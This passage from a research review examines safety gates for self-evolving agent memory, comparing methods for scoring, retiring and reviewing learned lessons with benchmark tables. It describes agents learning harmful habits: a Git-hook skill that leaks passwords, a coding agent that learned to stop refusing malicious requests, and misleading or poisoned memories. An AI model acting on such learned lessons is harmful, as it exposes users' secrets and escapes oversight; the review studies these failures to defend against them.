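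Retirement had the largest effect. Without it, the agent completed 30 more tasks and caused harm in only two more. Retirement thus accounts for most of SafeEvolve's loss of usefulness. It had little safety benefit in these tests, although the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often without it.

When an outcome is harmful, SafeEvolve blames every skill the agent retrieved, which may explain this drawback. With AutoSkill, the system recorded 108 harmful outcomes, and 121 skills reached the limit of two marks. Those skills must have received at least 242 marks, or more than two per harmful outcome. Most of the marks must have come from malicious tasks, since the agent caused harm in only 15 of the 225 harmless learning tasks. A good skill for setting up containers could be retired because the agent happened to retrieve it when users asked for something harmful.

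A fairer method, like the one Al-Tawaha and colleagues used, would count harm against a skill only if the agent behaves safely on the same task without it. This requires rerunning the task without the skill in a sandbox, but only after a harmful outcome.

Other checks confirm that the parts work as designed. No skill that reached the harm limit was retrieved again. In 32 successful edits, the critic's risk score fell by an average of 0.53 with AutoSkill and 0.40 with EvoSkill, although only three of the edits were for EvoSkill. The lower scores are weak evidence that the edits made the skills safer, because the same critic scored the skills before and after, and the system accepts only edits that lower the score.

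### Scoring usefulness and labelling risk

A system can also adjust how often an agent uses a lesson without retiring it. For each lesson, the system in *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) stores the original task, the advice, a usefulness score Q and a label describing possible risks. For a new task, it selects lessons from sufficiently similar tasks and keeps those with the highest Q.

After the task, a language model called the Evaluator estimates how much each retrieved lesson contributed to the result. The system then updates the score:

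Q_new = Q + α × c × (r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, c is the lesson's contribution from 0 to 1, and α is the learning rate, set to 0.2. A new lesson starts at Q = 0.5. If it was entirely responsible for the outcome, its score rises to 0.6 after a success or drops to 0.4 after a failure. If c is only 0.1, the score moves by 0.01. This is more precise than blaming every retrieved skill equally, as SafeEvolve does, but it depends on how well the Evaluator identifies causes.

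The score measures only task success, so the Git-hook skill would gain points every time it produced a working hook. TAME handles harm through the label, which the Evaluator writes before storage by comparing the lesson with a set of written principles. The label goes into the prompt with the lesson, where it may make the agent more careful, but it doesn't block the lesson or lower its ranking. The published update rule changes only Q, so a label that misses a risk at storage stays unchanged.

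Cheng and colleagues tested TAME on their own benchmark, Trust-Memevo. Agents first learn from harmless tasks in science, mathematics, tool use and programming, with feedback only on whether each answer was correct. The researchers then freeze the memory and test the agents on separate cases covering safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness, leaving out categories that don't fit the domain. The table shows the share of cases the agents handled acceptably with an empty memory and after all learning.

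| Domain (test cases) | Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | Qwen3-32B, TAME | GPT-5.2, ReasoningBank | GPT-5.2, TAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (946) | 80.2% → 79.9% | 82.3% → 81.6% | 81.3% → 79.8% | 81.7% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics (700) | 55.0% → 50.7% | 58.2% → 56.9% | 69.0% → 67.3% | 70.4% → 71.1% |
| Tool use (298) | 77.5% → 76.2% | 81.2% → 79.5% | 75.8% → 58.1% | 76.2% → 72.8% |
| Programming (385) | 46.2% → 39.5% | 52.2% → 52.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 85.7% → 84.7% |

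TAME both started and finished ahead of ReasoningBank in all eight comparisons. Because it led before either system had stored a lesson, part of its final lead must come from something other than its handling of memory. The change during learning is a better measure, and on that TAME did better in five comparisons and slightly worse in three. Its strongest result was with GPT-5.2 on tool use, where ReasoningBank lost 17.7 points and TAME lost 3.4.

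A separate safety guard sometimes worked much better than TAME. When the researchers added one to ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B handled 76.9% of the programming cases acceptably after learning, compared with 52.2% for TAME.

TAME's effect on task success was also mixed. With TAME, GPT-5.2 solved 73.3% of 150 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 58.7% for the best earlier method. But on tool use, it succeeded 44.0% of the time with TAME and 48.6% with no memory.

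The researchers then removed the risk labels and the contribution scores, using the science tasks.

| Version | Acceptable after first set of tasks | Acceptable after both sets | Correct on first set | Correct on second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAME | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.8% | 63.3% |
| No labels | 80.2% | 80.7% | 88.4% | 63.0% |
| No labels or contribution scores | 79.3% | 80.2% | 87.8% | 62.0% |

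Removing the labels made a difference of about seven cases out of 946 after the first set of tasks, and no difference after both sets. Shao and colleagues' "for reference only" instruction also had a limited effect. A label that the agent can ignore is a weak safeguard for a lesson like the Git hook.

### How many failures should retire a lesson?

A single failure may be bad luck, but a system that waits for many failures before retiring a lesson will keep using it long after it has stopped working. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats retiring a lesson as a sequential test, which updates its evidence after each use and stops once the evidence is strong enough.

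Suppose a lesson normally fails 5% of the time, and the question is whether a change in the facts has raised this to 25%. A failure is five times as likely if the change has happened. A success is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.75/0.95. The test takes the logarithm of each ratio as a weight:

failure: ln(0.25 / 0.05) = ln 5 = 1.61

success: ln(0.75 / 0.95) = −0.24

One failure therefore counts for about seven successes. The system adds the weight of each new result to a running total S, but never lets the total fall below zero:

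S_new = max(0, S + weight)

The system retires the lesson when S reaches a chosen threshold. For a healthy lesson, the weights pull S down by an average of 0.14 per use, which keeps it close to zero. If the lesson starts failing 25% of the time, S rises by about 0.22 per use on average and reaches a threshold of 7 after roughly 30 uses. Five failures in a row would also be enough to reach it. A higher threshold leads to fewer mistaken retirements but slower detection.

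Vote counts that give successes and failures equal weight do much worse. At a failure rate of 25%, a lesson still gains three upvotes for every downvote, so its count keeps rising. Early successes also raise the count so high that later failures take a long time to cancel them. Under a rule like ExpeL's, a lesson that starts at 2 and succeeds in 95 of its first 100 uses reaches 92. If it then began to fail 60% of the time, its count would drop by an average of only 0.2 per use and take about 460 more uses to reach zero.

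Zhou and colleagues prove that a lesson whose failure rate rises to 25% has at least an 89% chance of never being retired under an ExpeL-style count, and at least a 50% chance under an ACE-style count. Both counts are idealized versions that record one vote for each verified use, whereas in the original systems a language model determines the votes.

Setting a floor helps by limiting the credit that old successes can build up, but detection with equal weights is still slow. With thresholds that wrongly retire a healthy lesson about once in 160,000 uses, the seven-to-one weights detect the change in 41 uses, and equal weights take 5.7 times as long.

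The researchers tested these rules with five small open models that answered questions from a database whose facts changed over time. Each stored memory was a shortcut to answers that the model would otherwise have needed several steps to work out. Across the five models, 156 of these memories became outdated in the comparison.

| Retirement rule | Outdated memories still in use at the end | Average uses before retirement |
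|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style count | 50% | 4,069 |
| ACE-style count | 47% | 3,949 |
| Sequential test | 2% | 67 |

The averages count any delay longer than 10,000 uses as 10,000. Most of these memories failed far more than 25% of the time after the change, so the vote counts were slow even when the problem was severe.

A notice that a fact has changed can work faster than any count. In the full system, a new memory first runs in the background while the model answers normally, and the system trusts it only after enough evidence that it is worth using. When notified that the relevant facts have changed, the system withdraws the memory and restarts this process. When every change came with a notice, the system gave no outdated answers. When only half did, a system that relied on notices alone gave 325 outdated answers per 10,000 questions, and adding the sequential test reduced this to 28.

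Strictly retiring memories isn't always the most useful approach, because a slightly outdated memory can still beat a small model working from scratch. In a history of real changes to Wikidata, a public database, typically only 3.3% of the answers behind a memory changed each year. On this data, the vote counts gave about three times as many outdated answers as the version of the system that didn't withdraw memories on notice, but their overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher.

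The method needs a verifier that checks exactly whether each answer was right. Such a check is possible for database queries and code with tests, but not for a general lesson about when to ask permission. The method also needs estimates of the failure rate before and after a change. Zhou and colleagues leave noisy verifiers and language-model judges to future work.

By the same calculation, harm needs different weights from ordinary failure. If a safe lesson leads to harm in 0.1% of uses and an unsafe one in 5%, one harmful result has a weight of ln 50 = 3.91 and one harmless result a weight of −0.05, so it takes about 78 harmless results to offset one harmful result. SafeEvolve's limit of two harmful uses is stricter because harmless uses never lower the count, which also means that the judge's false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless tasks, a harmless skill will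 reach the limit after about 50 uses on average. If a lesson could leak passwords, it would be safer to quarantine it after the first harmful result and have a person check the verdict.

### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

To judge a lesson again, a reviewer needs a record of how it has performed. Wang, Dong and colleagues' MemGuard stores each lesson with a score for the run that produced it, the verifier's confidence, a label such as "verified success", and the time of the check. A lesson becomes active only if its score is at least 0.70 and the confidence is at least 0.60. After that, the record affects how high the lesson ranks in retrieval, which lesson takes precedence when two conflict, and which ones the system archives. The system stores lessons from failures separately and presents them as warnings.

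Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with a version that used the same kind of verifier only once, at admission. MemGuard scored 1.1 to 6.4 points higher in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. In one audit, the verifier had wrongly accepted 60 items, and the later checks stopped 38 of them before they became active. The researchers measured task success but didn't measure whether the agents became safer.

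Cui and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, give each rule a log of every time the system evaluated it. Each entry records whether the rule helped or hurt and under what conditions, so the log can show why confidence in a rule has fallen, which a score or label can't do. Once the real outcome is known, a model judges whether the rule helped by comparing the agent's reasoning with and without the rules. The system adds to the log but never overwrites it. It can deactivate a rule that repeatedly fails, but it keeps the rule and its log in case the old conditions return.

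Cui and colleagues tested the design on forecasts for five large American stocks, using four years of prices for learning and one year for testing. They report that, compared with having no rules, the same accumulated experience made forecasts worse when nothing managed it and better when the full system managed it. The test is narrow, and profit is a poor measure of safety.

Still, a log of this kind would suit the Git-hook skill. One entry might record that the skill did what a user wanted in a project whose owner had asked for the upload, and another that it leaked passwords from a fresh copy of a different project. A single score would average the two results, but a reviewer with both entries could see that the upload is appropriate only when explicitly requested and restrict the skill to those cases.

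## Alternatives to a gate

A gate is necessary only if the agent writes lessons for itself and keeps them. An operator could instead store only records of past tasks, let the agent correct its memory as it works, or supply lessons written by people. Each approach has some supporting evidence, but most of it concerns task success, and each still leaves something to review.

### Keeping records and discarding lessons

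*More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026) presents Anti-Persistence, a memory design that keeps a record of what happened in each task but discards the lessons the agent drew from it.

The researchers' main concern is error reproduction, in which a mistake passes from a lesson into the agent's runs and then into a new lesson. Suppose a shopping agent has learned to buy the first product whose name matches the request. It buys the wrong size several times, and the system stores those runs. If someone later deletes the lesson, a model that reads the runs, in which the agent always buys the first match, may write the same rule again.

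Their direct evidence for this cycle is weak. They flagged a lesson as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five points less often than agents that didn't. In most of six settings, a lesson was more likely to be flagged if it came from runs that had used a flagged lesson. But agents may retrieve some lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would produce the same pattern, and the researchers don't report group sizes. They describe the result as an association, not proof of a cause.

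Anti-Persistence stores every task with its full record and its outcome. When a new task arrives, a selector chooses one of four ways to use similar records:

- It shows the records to the agent unchanged.
- A model extracts useful action patterns from successful runs.
- A model turns successful runs into an overall plan.
- A model writes warnings based on failed runs.

The selector favors options that have worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the last three because they need an extra model call. It also occasionally tries rarely used options. After the task, the system stores the new record and deletes the temporary guidance.

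The researchers tested this with three open models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted 134, 100 or 60 new tasks, depending on the benchmark. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, each run three times. The call counts are calculated from the published results.

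| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Records, with temporary lessons (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Records only | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Lessons only | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% | 9.5 |

Anti-Persistence had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Storing the temporary guidance instead of deleting it lowered the success rate in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 points. Lessons therefore seem to help when a model writes them for the current task, but to do harm when the agent keeps them.

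Keeping only records has too small an efficiency advantage over Anti-Persistence to matter. It took fewer calls in five of the nine combinations, and the number of calls doesn't reflect how much text the model has to process in each one.

Anti-Persistence's gain over plain records may also depend on how many records it retrieves and how quickly it discounts old results. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, it completed 54.0% of tasks, compared with 50.7% for plain records, but the eight other settings the researchers tried all scored below plain records. On ALFWorld, all eight scored above plain records.

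### What repeated rewriting does

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a May 2026 paper, claims that rewriting experience into lessons makes memory worse. Its clearest experiment uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from those puzzles.

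When the model wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved 100% of them. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle and went through the set repeatedly, accuracy fell to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, which contradicts the results in the body.) Some decline is likely when researchers select puzzles a model has already solved, because a lucky success may not repeat. But luck can't explain why accuracy didn't fall with the lessons written in one pass.

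The researchers then repeated the test ten times with 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten.

Experiments to find the cause restricted what the model could see and change during each update. The accuracy figures are for GPT-5.4 after 400 updates.

| What an update may do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add lessons and rewrite old ones | 43.2% |
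| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Forbidding rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. The larger problem seems to be that old lessons influence new ones, which also makes a contaminated store hard to repair. A designer could reduce this influence by having the model write each lesson from the records alone. Letting the model delete lessons also helped, which suggests that removing bad lessons is worthwhile even when the store keeps growing.

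The researchers want systems to keep the original records and write lessons selectively, instead of after every task. They call this selective writing "gating", but their gate checks whether a lesson is worth writing, not whether it is safe.

Revision can also correct mistakes. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a household agent that ran out of steps while looking for an apple and a potato. After later runs found both kinds of object, the agent's revised memory attributed the earlier failures to the number of steps searching took. This single example, abridged and paraphrased in the paper, shows only that updates can improve a memory.

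### Why records still need review

Supporters of gating can point out that raw records also contain errors. *More Memory, Worse Agents* acknowledges that temporary guidance can still affect later tasks through the stored records.

The Git hook example shows how this could happen. The record of the first session contains the user's explicit request to send the environment file to a team address. When someone later asks for the standard hooks, a model that reads this record is more likely to notice the difference between the two requests than one that reads only a distilled skill. But the published prompt for writing a plan instructs the model to identify what successful runs have in common and doesn't mention harm. If the model copies the upload step, the system stores a second successful run, in which the agent sends out passwords in response to an ordinary request. The next model to read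 that record has less reason to question the upload.

The evidence on permissions also suggests that storing raw records instead of lessons isn't enough. Liang and colleagues' agents often skipped necessary checks even when they had the raw transcript of a routine task instead of a note about it. Records can also contain addresses and passwords that a well-written lesson would leave out.

Supporters of gating can also argue that good lessons are worth keeping. In a small test in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, an agent completed 7 of 30 AppWorld tasks with no lessons, 12 with correct lessons and 6 with deliberately wrong ones. Discarding every lesson gives up the substantial gain from correct ones unless a model can work out the same advice again each time.

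However, the paper's one direct test of a gate favours Anti-Persistence. Having GPT-5.5 screen each new lesson before a lessons-only WebShop agent could store it raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. Anti-Persistence reached 56.0%, but adding the screened lessons to it lowered this to 44.0%. The result counts against this screening method, which relied on a model's judgment. It doesn't show how lessons that had passed tests on other tasks would have done, and it doesn't measure safety.

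Records also become unwieldy as they accumulate. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found raw records competitive with lessons in most of its comparisons, but the researchers don't consider them a long-term solution because they grow without limit. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reaches a similar view and adds that errors spread through memories that grow this way.

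Anti-Persistence therefore removes write-time review of lessons, but a reviewer must now decide which records are safe to retrieve and check the temporary guidance, which is new for every task. A gate can approve a stored lesson once and let the agent use it a hundred times. Temporary lessons would need up to a hundred checks for the same protection, though each check could take the current request into account.

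### Letting the agent correct its memory

An agent could also fix bad memories when it comes across them. The best argument for this is that many bad memories look reasonable until a particular request exposes the problem. "Coffee relieved my headache" may be a true report, and a write-time reviewer would have little reason to reject it. The memory becomes dangerous when someone with a heart condition asks how much coffee to drink.

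Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *MemEvoBench* with 108 questions and 83 tool-use tasks. The questions cover 36 types of risk in health, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. One privacy risk is treating a user's one-time consent as permanent. Another is applying a single good experience too widely, as when someone who safely gives their address to delivery companies asks whether to give it to a stranger buying their laptop.

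Each question comes with both correct and misleading memories. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a warning, apply a past success too broadly, or repeat bad advice as if it came from several sources. The tool tasks use records of earlier workflows, some of which include mistakes such as forwarding private details or sharing a document without checking the recipient.

Every case has three rounds, and the agent's response is added to its memory after each one. In some runs, a model plays a biased user who praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. Another model judges whether each response is harmful. A response counts as harmful even if it only fails to warn about the risk, so these harm rates will tend to be higher than under a narrower definition.

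Some agents had ordinary instructions, some had additional safety instructions, and some could also use a tool to replace a misleading memory before answering. The table shows average harm rates in the third round across nine models, calculated from the published results.

| Type of case | Ordinary instructions | Safety instructions | Correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 75% | 55% | 35% |
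| Questions, biased feedback | 86% | 70% | 50% |
| Tool tasks | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 90% | 87% | 82% |

On the questions, the correction tool did much better than instructions alone, which is consistent with the partial success of prompt-based remedies in other tests. But agents with the tool could also search the web for these questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting memory and how much from looking up the answer.

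Xie and colleagues also reran three of the models without any memories. The average harm rate on the questions across all three rounds fell from 76% to 49%, so the misleading memories did cause harm. With the correction tool, the same three models averaged 40%. Correcting a bad memory shouldn't by itself make an agent safer than having no memory, so some of that improvement probably came from web searches or from the correct memories in the mixture. In every round, Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three, was safer with no memory than with the tool.

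The comparison without memory also weakens two of the benchmark's other results. On the tool tasks, the two models tested were about as harmful without memories as with them, so most of that harm must have another source. Both models also became more harmful from the first round to the third even without memory. The later tasks may be harder, so a rise between rounds isn't good evidence of misevolution.

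When Xie and colleagues ran the tool tasks with A-MEM, a more elaborate memory system, harm rates were higher with the correction tool than without it in 10 of 12 comparisons. They concluded that the correction tool still improved safety with A-MEM, but this is true only for the questions.

### The correcting agent as a reviewer

An agent that decides which memories are misleading is carrying out a reuse-time review. It knows the current request, but it may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the memory. If it spots a bad memory with probability d each time it comes up, it will act on that memory

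(1 − d) / d

times on average before correcting it. That is once if d is 0.5 and four times if d is 0.2. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent. In practice, an agent that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, and in *MemEvoBench* most models became worse at identifying misleading memories in later rounds.

Corrections can also introduce errors. The tool replaces the original text, so an agent that wrongly changes a good memory could damage every later task that uses it. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping the original in quarantine and sending the replacement through the same gate as any new lesson.

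Giving agents more control over their memory doesn't prevent decline. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a coding agent could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory over 400 updates while it worked on ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
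| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring from the best score exaggerates the decline, as it did for Shang and colleagues' ungated store, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point. But the other three models ended up no better than without memory, and two of them were clearly worse. An agent that manages its own memory therefore still needs some outside check on whether the memory is helping.

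### Lessons written by people

People can write an agent's skills in advance, so that nothing the agent does adds to the store. This would have prevented the coding agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment from learning not to refuse malicious requests. Experts may also know things that an agent wouldn't discover for itself.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such skills help. The benchmark has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and software engineering, each with a set of curated skills and a program that checks the result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

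In three of the combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

This comparison provides little evidence about lessons from experience. The agents wrote these skills before attempting the task, under instructions not to solve it, so they had no successes or failures to learn from. The cause of the low scores is also unclear. In an audit of runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the self-written skills in 10 of 12 cases. Unread skills shouldn't make an agent worse than having none, and the few missing runs could account for at most about three points. The audited runs were extreme cases and may not be typical.

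In one audited example, a self-written skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object wrongly treated the measurements as millimetres. The agent followed the skill without question, and its answer was off by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill explicitly warned against this assumption. The error is less clear-cut than it looks, however, because the developers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre interpretation.

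The gain from curated skills is probably larger than an ordinary team would see. The maintainers accepted 87 of the 400 tasks that contributors submitted. They rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, which favours a large average gain. They also chose skills from the top quarter by quality. These scored an average of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for publicly shared skills in general.

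Agents also benefit less from good skills when they have to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that, on 84 of the tasks, performance fell substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and fell further when the curated skills were mixed with irrelevant ones.

Expert skills can also do harm. With curated skills, average success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, usually because a skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54, so some of these losses may be chance. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier version of the benchmark in which 16 of 84 tasks got worse, one of them by 39.3 points. In that version, self-written skills lowered average success by only 1.3 points. The tasks have since changed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores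 from different versions aren't directly comparable.

*SkillsBench* measures usefulness, not safety, so a curated skill that also leaked a password could still earn full marks.

The quality of these skills also came from a review process. Each submission had to pass automated checks, including one for skills that gave away the answer. A maintainer then read it and ran agents with and without the skills, spending at least 30 minutes on the review. This process was a write-time gate, and it worked well enough to produce a useful collection.

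Human authorship makes review more manageable, because people write far fewer skills than an agent that learns from every task, but it doesn't remove the need for review. It works best for procedures that rarely change, since someone has to update the skills by hand when a tool or policy changes. A human author can also make the same mistake as an agent. A team leader could write the Git-hook skill with the upload step because her own team needs it, then share it with the whole company, so a reviewer would still have to ask who else will use it.
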